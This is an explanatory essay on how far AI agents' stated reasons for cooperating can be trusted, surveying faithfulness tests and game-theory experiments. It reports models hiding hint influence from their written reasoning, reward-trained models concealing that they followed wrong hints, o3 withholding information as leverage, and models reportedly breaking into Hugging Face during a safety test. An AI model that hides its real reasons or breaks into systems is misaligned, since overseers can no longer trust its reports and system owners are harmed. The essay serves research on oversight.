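# How AI agents explain their cooperative decisions, and how far the explanations can be trusted

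## What does it mean for an AI agent to explain why it cooperated?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions over several steps, using tools or messages. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes agents that browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents. In a team, one agent may write software while another tests it and a third decides what happens next. Each agent repeatedly makes cooperative decisions about whether to share information, follow or refuse a request, or accept another agent's work.

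Developers can require an agent to state its reason for each decision to cooperate. This is useful because agents sometimes act together in ways nobody asked for. For example, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026. How far a stated reason can be trusted depends on what it claims and how the model came to write it.

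### Reason, role and output

Suppose a coder agent on a small software team writes a patch (a change to a program). A tester agent runs the tests and passes the patch to a reviewer agent with this note: "I approved it because the tests passed and my job is to unblock the team."

Part of the note concerns the agent's output, meaning what it produces, which here is an approval. Anyone with access to the message log can verify this part by looking up whether the tester sent an approval, and for which version of the patch. The version matters because if the coder edited a file after the test run, the approval covers code that nobody tested.

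The note also describes an agent's role, or job, in the team. The evidence for the role is the assignment, either the instructions a person wrote when setting up the team or the message in which a coordinating agent handed out the work. If those instructions tell the tester to block any patch that arrives without new tests, the tester has misdescribed its job, even if the approval is real and every test passed.

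The last thing to check is the reason. A reviewer can confirm from the log that the tests passed and that the tester approved the patch, but not that the tester approved it because the tests passed. Perhaps the tester would have approved anything from that coder. The reason depends partly on whether the tester would have held the patch back if the tests had failed, and the log only records what did happen. To find out, someone has to run the case again with failing tests, or look at what went on inside the model the first time.

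### How the model writes its note

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and special characters. It takes in all the text so far, produces one new token, adds it to the text and runs again. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes two main components that process the text between input and output. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptron layers process the information at each position. The model's activations are the numbers these layers produce, and its internal computation is the numerical activity that leads from input to output.

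Some of a model's reasoning never appears as text. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". The model had written nothing about Texas, but the researchers found activity inside it that represented Texas before it answered. When they replaced that activity with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A deliberate change to one factor, in the input or inside the model, is called an intervention. This one justifies saying that the Texas step helped produce the answer and did not merely accompany it.

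Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it answers or acts. An after-the-fact explanation is an account it gives once it has made the decision. If the tester worked through the test results in text before approving, that text is written reasoning. If it wrote its note after approving, the note is an after-the-fact explanation. Huang and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) covers both explaining before answering and explaining afterward.

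Text that a model writes before a decision can change that decision, because it is part of the input from which the model computes it. Huang and colleagues point out that writing out steps often improves a model's answers to mathematics problems, which suggests that models do use what they write. Text written after a decision cannot have influenced it, though it may still describe it correctly.

An explanation written before a decision is not guaranteed to be accurate either. A model can settle on an answer internally and then write steps that lead up to it, and models are getting better at working without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing anything down, as do models with certain architectural changes. The researchers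 call their measures imperfect proxies, but they expect written reasoning to reveal less about models as they become more capable. This matters especially for agents because developers commonly have one agent monitor another by reading its actions and planning text, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains.

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's after-the-fact explanation cannot reflect the process that produced its output. Generating the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model", a new series of next-token predictions fitted to the request. On Sarkar's account, the model has no access during that execution to the activations and parameters that produced the original output. Asking for the answer and explanation in a single prompt may affect the answer, but the explanation is still not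 grounded in how the model produced that answer.

Sarkar is right that one process produces both texts, but the conclusion rests on the premise about access, which looks too strong. Attention layers carry forward information from the activations at earlier positions, so some trace of the computation behind O can reach the model while it writes E, at least as long as the earlier text is still in its input. An agent that answers a week later from a summary has only the summary. Experiments are needed to find out whether models use these traces to describe what they did, or write what a person would typically say.

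In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) accept Sarkar's point about access but conclude only that genuine introspection is unlikely. They also worry that asking a model for an explanation can change the decision itself. For example, a tester that must justify every approval may approve different patches from one that doesn't have to.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

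An explanation is plausible if it convinces its readers, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish between these properties because an explanation can have either without the other.

A model can explain its answer with a valid method that it didn't actually use. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit, and combined them to get 95. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, in which one carries the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way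 of doing arithmetic.

The researchers could make this comparison because the sum is so short. Anthropic says that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that at the time a person needed several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. A tester's approval may follow thousands of words of code and messages, so the same comparison would probably be much harder.

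An explanation can be faithful even if it is unflattering or the decision was bad. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model can get an answer wrong and still report accurately the reasoning that led it there. If the tester wrote "I approved it because the coder asked twice", and this was true, the team would learn something it could act on. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the opposite case, an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is unfaithful, the judge may base a decision about the defendant's liberty on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

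Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because people who could already see how a model reached its decision would not need the explanation. The same presumably applies when a reviewer agent reads the tester's note and finds it sensible. Any test of faithfulness has to rest on something other than a reader's impression. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation is always a simplification, so they would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input. For example, the tester's notes might be dependable when a test fails outright and close to worthless on borderline patches.

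The wording around agents can also affect what they report. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) asked four leading models of late 2025 to submit data to a system that, without their knowledge, rejected every attempt. With each action, the models had to rate their own strain from 1 to 7. One of the available tools was described as resetting the model's "processing state" but did nothing for the task. After using it, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, although no run succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. Szeider leaves open that the wording shifted some real internal state, in which case the ratings could be faithful without reflecting progress on the task. The models were reporting a state rather than reasons for a decision, but a mandatory field attached to every action is also an obvious way to collect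 reasons from a team of agents.

### What cooperation costs

What an agent's reason has to account for depends on the situation. In a social dilemma each player gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time without knowing the other's choice. With typical payoffs, A's points first, it looks like this:

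| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between players A and B, if B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. B faces the same choice, so two players who each look after their own score get 1 point each, when both would have got 3 by cooperating. An agent that cooperates in a single round gives up points, so to explain its choice it has to name something that outweighed them, such as an instruction or concern for the other player. When the game repeats, the agent can also have a selfish reason to cooperate, because doing so may earn it more points in later rounds.

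People can often help others without losing anything themselves, and *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game built around this situation. Ten agents play for 20 rounds, and each has tasks that require pieces of information held by others. An agent earns $10,000 for every task it submits. Sending a piece to another agent doesn't change the sender's revenue, and the sender keeps its copy. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole group. An agent therefore has no self-interested reason either to share or to withhold information, but the instructions clearly favour sharing. If an agent withholds information and says it was protecting its own revenue, it is mistaken about the rules.

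Assigned teamwork, as in the tester's case, often has no scores. People or other agents hand out jobs, and a job can require refusal. For example, a tester that rejects a broken patch is serving the team, even if the coder would prefer otherwise. In this setting, "it was my job" fits nearly any decision, so it is usually plausible but tells the reader little.

### Different causes of the same act

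Several things could have caused the tester's approval. The team's software might score testers by how many patches they pass, which would give the tester an incentive to approve. Its prompt might include an instruction to keep work moving. The log in its input might contain twenty earlier approvals, and a model that works by continuing text may add another by imitation. Or training might have rewarded agreeable answers and left the model with a habit of accepting whatever its teammates present confidently. The tester could write exactly the same note in each case.

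Yadav and colleagues' results show that such causes affect different models differently. Under identical instructions and payoffs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a program that played perfectly, while OpenAI's o3 completed 17%. o3 reached 95% when software automatically answered all of its requests, so lack of skill does not explain its low score. When software sent out all the requests and the models had to decide whether to answer them, o3 reached 15% and Gemini 99%. Since the rules and instructions were the same, the difference must lie in the models, most likely in the effects of their training.

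Yet incentives changed o3's behaviour. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled the number of tasks that a group of o3 agents completed, but raised Gemini's total by only about 1%. For GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, an explicit instruction to request what it needed, send what others asked for and submit finished work at once roughly doubled the total. If o3 and Gemini each share a piece while the bonus is on offer, both might write "I sent it to help the group". Gemini would probably have sent the piece without the bonus, but o3 often would not have, so o3's explanation omits a cause of its decision.

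Causes can also overlap. If the tester had both an instruction to keep work moving and a trained habit of agreeing, either alone might have been enough for the approval. If so, the tester would still have approved with one of them removed, and an explanation that named just one would be only partly right.

### The human precedent

People, too, can be wrong about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

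Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this position infer their reasons from a general theory of what would lead someone to such a choice, rather than observing what led them to it. Another of their studies supports this more directly. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them without a passage about a baby's filthy crib. Leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had added to the effect. Students who had read the extract without the passage predicted almost the same effect as the others reported, so the readers' reports about themselves contained little that an outsider could not have guessed.

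Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies do not show that people could never report accurately on such processes. Other psychologists have disputed the broader conclusion ever since. Nisbett and Wilson also allowed that reports are sometimes correct, when the real cause happens to be the one anybody would name. The tester's note could be correct in this way, since someone who had seen only the job description and the test results could also have written it.

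## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is faithful?

To check an explanation like the tester's note, researchers run the model again under changed conditions and see whether it behaves as the explanation implies. Some experiments change the model's activations, which requires access that outsiders often lack. Others require only sending the model different text. In these, researchers can plant a hint in the prompt, use the explanation to predict further decisions, have the model edit its own input, or reword the situation.

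### Hidden hints

In a hidden-hint test, a researcher asks a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint at one of the answers added to the prompt. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it. The score is the share of these switches in which the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who built biases into prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an expert. The biases shifted the models' answers, but the models didn't mention the biases in their written reasoning.

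In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic applied the test to two older models, from early 2025, that reason at length in text before they answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and could use the answer if it chose. Claude mentioned the troubling hints 41% of the time and R1 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

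Anthropic also rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the scenarios their written reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time. A tester that earns a higher score for every patch it passes has a similar incentive. Anthropic cautions that these were contrived multiple-choice quizzes, which may have been too easy for the models to need written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model might have to write down what it relies on.

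Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so Anthropic's figures don't hold for reasoning models in general. The models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) and hints that invited them to agree with the user (53.9%). An agent in a team can meet similar hints in a log full of earlier approvals or from a confident coder.

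Young's keyword search also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it in the answer, but a keyword search can't distinguish this from an answer that simply leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, teammates who see only an agent's final message will learn less than someone who can read its reasoning.

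These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning. Their overall rates span 12.9 percentage points, their rates for a single type of hint differ by as much as 43.4 points, and the ranking of the models changes with the classifier. A keyword search counts any mention of the hint, while a model judge (a language model that scores another model's text) can check whether the reasoning presents the hint as a basis for its conclusion.

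A model that switches to a correct hinted answer might have reached it on a second try without the hint. *CRoS* (2026) therefore uses only wrong hints, on questions that the model answers correctly without them. It also has the model write its own answer instead of choosing from a list, so that the model can't pick the hinted option by guessing.

Researchers also disagree about what it means when an explanation omits the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such an explanation may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short text has to leave out most of the computation. On three fairly small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of explanations as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava then took reasoning that a model had written under a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, and attached it to the original question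 with the hint removed. This made the hinted answer more likely. The reasoning had therefore carried part of the hint's influence, and was not just a justification written after the model had settled on its answer.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They sampled many explanations for each question and measured the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance came close to 90% with 16 samples. But it can only rise as more samples are taken. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 89% chance of at least one mention in 16 samples. Zaman and Srivastava reply that hints hidden in metadata or visual markers showed hardly any rise, so the type of hint matters. That seems right, but a reviewer normally gets only one note from the tester.

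I think the hint test measures disclosure. A model that fails it has left out something that affected its answer, although the reasons it gave may be real. Passing shows that the model disclosed one cause that a researcher planted, but it might not disclose causes that nobody thought to plant.

### Predicting the next decision

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that hint tests rely on a weakness that fades as models improve. Newer models still follow hints, but less often when the hint is wrong. They propose instead measuring how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

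A model first answers a question and explains its answer. An observer, in their experiments another language model, sees the question and answer and predicts what the first model will answer in a slightly different case. The observer then predicts again with the explanation in view. The difference in accuracy is the absolute gain. Because an observer that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, Mayne, Kang and colleagues divide the gain by the largest possible improvement:

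normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an agent cooperates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and explains that it did so because the other player cooperated in the last round. A researcher prepares 100 similar situations, changing details such as the other player's last move or the number of rounds left. An observer predicts the agent's choice correctly in 70 of them without the explanation and in 79 with it. The absolute gain is 9 percentage points. The normalised gain is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removed, which is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%. A rise from 90 to 99 would also be an absolute gain of 9 points, but the normalised gain would be 90%.

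Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most pairs came from tables of real data, such as patient records from which the model had to determine whether someone had heart disease. Explanations helped for every model, with absolute gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%.

An explanation could help the observer simply because it is sensible. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Mayne, Kang and colleagues see this as evidence that models have some self-knowledge that outsiders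 lack. They may be right, but about nine tenths of the benefit came from text that another capable model could supply. That other model is in much the same position as Nisbett and Wilson's students, who predicted how readers of the novel would report being affected.

Averages also hide bad cases. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could drive straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It drove straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Across all models, the normalised gain was lowest on such dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest on diabetes cases, at 42.8%. Choosing between one's own score and the group's seems more like a moral dilemma than a diabetes case, so I expect results for cooperative decisions to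 be nearer the low end, though the researchers didn't test this.

A high score shows that a model's explanations carry information about its behaviour in nearby cases, but not that any particular explanation is faithful. An explanation could also score well by naming something that usually accompanies the real cause.

### Having the model edit its own input

A model can also state what would have changed its decision, and a researcher can check that directly. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), the model first classified a text, for example calling a film review negative. It then made the smallest edit it expected to reverse its answer and classified the edited text. The score, called the flip rate, is the share of edits that reversed the answer.

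Model size made a large difference when Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from two families on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. The smallest models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, made edits that reversed their own answers between 4% and 51% of the time, depending on the family and task. For the largest, with 70 to 72 billion, the rate was 87% to 94%. Having the model list the decisive words before editing them brought the edits closer to what people would have marked as important, but did not consistently raise the flip rate and often lowered it. This is a small example of how asking a model for reasons can make its explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

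However, a high flip rate can be easy to achieve. In one example, the model changed the description of a film from dull, predictable and unengaging to engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Any reader could have made that edit without knowing anything about the model.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, designed a stricter test. They used small tables that contained every possible combination of a few features, such as a person's age and education. By asking a model about every combination, they could find exactly where its answer changed and the smallest edit needed to change it. When models were free to make any edit, they nearly always reversed their answers, but they changed more than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 returned the largest house in the table in 46% of cases. When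 the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient edit, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the average share of edits that reversed the answer fell from 97% to 36%.

Kalyvas and colleagues did find that edits stayed close to the original text, but in ordinary language they had no way to find the smallest edit that would have worked. The two studies are compatible because a large model can often name a change that would alter its answer and still be wrong about how much change is needed. For example, an agent that cooperates might truthfully report that it would have defected against someone who had defected in every round. That wouldn't tell a partner whether a single defection would be enough.

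### Changing the wording and nothing else

The tests so far change something that should affect the decision. A researcher can also change something that shouldn't affect it and see whether the explanation changes. Szeider did this with a useless "reset" tool, after which models rated their strain lower.

The tool differed from a neutral one in its description and in the message it returned. To narrow down the cause, Szeider paired the soothing description with a neutral message in follow-up runs. This lowered the ratings by 1.29 points, about as much as the original description and message together. Szeider then told the models to report only on task outcomes and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still lowered their ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a useful comparison.

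We still can't tell from these runs whether the wording altered a real internal state. Szeider compares that possibility to a patient who takes a sugar pill and truthfully reports less pain. Either way, a coordinator could not use the ratings to judge how the task is going.

Passing this test is necessary for a trustworthy report of a task's status, as Szeider says, but not sufficient. A tester that attaches the same stock sentence to every approval would pass easily.

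### Models that answer differently from run to run

In July 2026 Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing faithfulness tests do not suit language models' explanations of themselves. The tests compare decisions across runs, so they assume that the decision changes when the reasoning changes, and only then. But a language model can give different answers, and different explanations, to an identical prompt. If the tester approves a patch when its tests pass and rejects it on a second run in which they fail, the change in decision might be due to chance.

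They also object that models react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma, so an edit meant to alter one factor may disturb the decision in some other way. They add that a model sometimes answers as if information were still in the input after it has been removed. For example, models have continued to classify a text's sentiment after researchers removed every word that expressed it. The paper is an opinion piece with no new experiments, so it doesn't show how much of the measured unfaithfulness these problems account for.

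Two of the studies above tested whether their results could be due to run-to-run variation or the wording of the question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues ran two of their models repeatedly and calculated how well an ideal observer would do by always predicting each model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, run-to-run variation would have limited this observer to a normalised gain of 77.8%, while the explanations achieved 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. This variation therefore explains some of the shortfall but not most of it. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways and put every version to Llama 3.3 70B. Of the edits that had originally failed to reverse its answer, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions.

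A tester can also measure the variation between runs and subtract it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a way to find the action that made an agent's run fail. The researcher restores the run to the moment before a suspect action, substitutes another action, and lets the agent continue five times. The researcher also does this with the original action, since the agent might have recovered by itself. Only the difference between the two success rates counts as an effect of the substitution. With five continuations, each success rate can change only in steps of 20 percentage points, so detecting small effects would take many more continuations.

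I think the argument from variation is a good reason to distrust a single re-run, but not to give up on testing. Variation does affect how much an explanation can account for. If the tester approves 90% of the time when tests pass and 20% when they fail, "because the tests passed" is a fair account of most approvals. If it approves 60% of the time in both cases, the test results made no difference, and its approval of this patch was partly luck. Repeating the test does less to answer the complaint about unnatural edits. Mayne, Kang and colleagues instead compare real cases that differ in one or two features, which works only where enough such cases exist.

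### When the other agents react

Most of these experiments test a model on its own. In a team, changing one agent's input can change the message it sends, which can change its teammates' replies and then its own next decision. Researchers can replay the teammates' recorded messages to isolate the effect on the agent's own choice, or let the teammates respond afresh to measure the effect on the whole team. The second method can't by itself establish why the agent chose as it did.

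*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) uses the second approach in a social-deduction game, in which players talk and vote. The researchers played 30 games and saved the game state at the start of each day. They then replayed each day with one player's wording changed and let every player respond anew from the first altered speech onward. The model could answer the same prompt differently even at its most predictable setting, so they also ran replays with no changes as a baseline.

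A hidden-hint test would need a baseline of runs without the hint, because a cooperative decision usually has no correct answer for the hint to overturn. Suppose an agent helps a teammate in 50 of 100 runs without the hint, and in 80 of 100 when the hint describes that teammate as senior. About 50 of the 80 would probably have happened anyway, so an agent that mentions seniority in only 30 of them isn't clearly hiding anything. Comparing several factors at once would make more sense. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses a measure like this, comparing how strongly each factor affects the model's choices with how often its explanations cite that factor as a reason. The hint should also be visible only to the agent under test, or its teammates may behave differently and give it another reason to help.

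For the prediction test, the observer should see the full history of play before any explanation. An agent that always copies its partner's last move is easy to predict from the moves alone, so an explanation can improve the prediction only slightly, and the normalised gain becomes unstable when its denominator is small. The observer should also predict one move at a time from a fixed history, because predicting a whole game would require guessing the other players' moves too.

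Changing one past move can make the rest of a game's record inconsistent. If an agent claims that it would have defected had its partner defected in round 3, a researcher has to change that move and replay the game from there, because the recorded later rounds contain both players' reactions to what really happened. The replay has to be repeated enough times to account for variation in both players' behavior. Changing only the partner's most recent move doesn't require a replay, because no later rounds depend on it. Edits to an agent's reasoning also affect what follows. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one and has the agent generate all later steps again. In a team, those later steps would include other agents' replies.

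A reframing test must first check whether rewording the prompt changes the agent's decision. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a suitable check for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which researchers present the same character description as prose, a list or a table, and vary the wording of the rules and the form of the game history. If an agent cooperates under one wording and defects under another, its two explanations may differ and both be faithful. It is more suspicious if the choice stays the same while the stated reason changes from loyalty to self-interest, unless the reason changes just as often when the wording stays the same.

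## What reasons do agents give for cooperating, and are those the causes?

Agents in cooperation games usually have to justify their moves in writing, which gives researchers thousands of stated reasons to compare. Some researchers sort these reasons into categories and see which categories accompany cooperation. Others change what the agents say they are responding to and check whether the agents then act differently.

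### Sorting reasons into categories

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among all seven agents, including any that had put in nothing. An agent therefore gets back only 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it contributes, so it does best by keeping its tokens. But if everyone contributes everything, each agent gets 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

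Each round, the agents could also choose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend to reward or punish one another. Each token spent either gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment.

The agents justified every choice in writing. GPT-4o then labelled each justification with all the reasons that applied from a list of 15. The list included selfish reasons, such as maximising one's payoff or free-riding, and social ones, such as encouraging cooperation or protecting a reputation. It also included avoiding risk, keeping things simple and gaining control over the game.

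Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then grouped the models by how they had behaved. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B sustained high contributions, while contributions from OpenAI's o1-mini collapsed. When deciding how much to contribute, the cooperative models argued for fostering cooperation 91.5% of the time, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini. o1-mini cited free-riding 28.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the cooperative models.

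The judge found at least one economic reason of any kind in 86.4% of the cooperative models' justifications and 92.0% of o1-mini's. Llama, for example, contributed all 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Under the rules, an agent in a group of seven loses about 0.77 tokens on each token it contributes, so contributing can raise its own payoff only if generous contributors earn rewards later. Llama mentioned that possibility in its justification.

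*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar judge in four games. Two were the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the third, a trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the fourth, the traveler's dilemma, two sellers name prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. The modern models almost always defected in the basic versions of these games. *CoopEval* then added mechanisms that can make cooperation advantageous. Players met the same partner repeatedly, met new partners who could see their past moves, let a mediator with a published plan decide for them, or agreed on contracts that attached payments to particular moves.

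The average payoff rose from 0.07 without a mechanism to 0.59 with repeated play, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. GPT-5.2 checked the agents' reasoning for 15 possible reasons, including reciprocity, trust and joint welfare. Under every mechanism, the most common reasons for cooperating were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy, which is one that a player can't improve on while the others keep to theirs.

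The cooperators in *CoopEval* mostly gave selfish reasons, while those in *Corrupted by Reasoning* mostly talked about cooperation. This may be because the mechanisms make cooperation profitable. But *CoopEval* also told every agent to maximise its own points, whereas *Corrupted by Reasoning* deliberately gave no goal. An agent told to maximise its points may repeat that instruction as a reason for whatever it does.

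Yadav and colleagues looked for reasons for refusing to help in 8,807 private thoughts that agents wrote before acting in the information-sharing game, where agents lose nothing by helping. In 39.3% of its thoughts, o3 wrote of withholding information or using it as leverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. For example, o3 wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." The thought fits o3's behaviour, but senders keep a copy of what they send, so waiting protected nothing. GPT-4.1-mini almost never wrote of withholding anything, but it still completed only 6% as many tasks as perfect play would, mostly because it failed to carry out the necessary steps.

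### Why a matching reason may not be the cause

The 63.4-point gap is between different models, and o1-mini was the only one in the defecting group. Its training could have produced both its low contributions and the way it talked about them, without the talk causing the contributions. Models certainly differ enough for this. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found cooperation rates across 25 models ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer was the best predictor of its rate.

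Even within one model, a third factor can produce both the stated reason and the decision. If everyone contributed generously in the last round, an agent may contribute again and write about cooperation because both continue the pattern in its input. The agents in the public goods game also saw their own justifications from the previous five rounds. An agent that has written three times that it wants to encourage cooperation may write it a fourth time by imitating its earlier text, so thousands of justifications are much weaker evidence than thousands of independent observations.

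Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The judge's instructions define free-riding as deliberately contributing little in order to benefit from others' efforts. An agent that contributes everything can hardly give that reason, so the category will correlate with low contributions whatever caused them. The gap is also smaller in justifications for rewards and punishments, where the judge found social reasons 91.2% of the time for the cooperative models and 82.6% for o1-mini.

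Even a more accurate judge would establish only what the agents wrote, not whether those reasons caused their decisions. In the main experiment, agents gave their reasoning before their contribution, while in one robustness check, a reworded version of the game, they gave the contribution first. Llama contributed an average of 18.7 tokens in the original and 18.8 in the reworded version, so it apparently didn't need to write out its argument before each contribution in order to cooperate. However, the check was a single run, and Llama could still see its justifications from earlier rounds.

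*CoopEval* also varied the probability that the game continues to another round, which affects one of the selfish reasons for cooperating, the prospect of more points in later rounds. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, a player gains 1 point by defecting against a cooperator. If the partner then defects forever, the player loses 1 point in every later round. Cooperation is therefore in the player's interest if the player expects at least one more round, which requires a continuation probability of at least 50%.

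Tewolde and colleagues tested 70%, 80% and 90% chances of a further round. Against a fixed partner, cooperation hardly changed, as expected if agents cooperate out of concern for future points, since all three values are above the threshold. When partners changed every round and could see each other's past moves, agents cooperated more when the chance of further rounds was lower, which concern for future points can't explain.

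### "We will choose alike"

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got nothing. They asked each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

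Many of the models reasoned as follows. If the similarity score is 60%, the agent assumes that the other player has a 60% chance of making the same choice as itself and will otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns the agent 2 points with a probability of 60% and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.2. If the agent defects, the other player defects in either case, and the agent gets 1 point. So it should cooperate. At 40% similarity, cooperating averages only 0.8 points, so the agent should defect. In general, cooperating averages 2*s* points at a similarity of *s*, so the agent should cooperate when similarity is above 50%.

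The threshold depends on what the agent assumes a player who doesn't match it will do. In one response, Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated that, at 80% similarity, cooperating pays 1.6 points on average and defecting pays 1.4. Those figures follow if a player who doesn't match does the opposite. Defecting then pays 1 point with probability *s* and 3 points otherwise, which averages 3 − 2*s* and raises the threshold to 75%.

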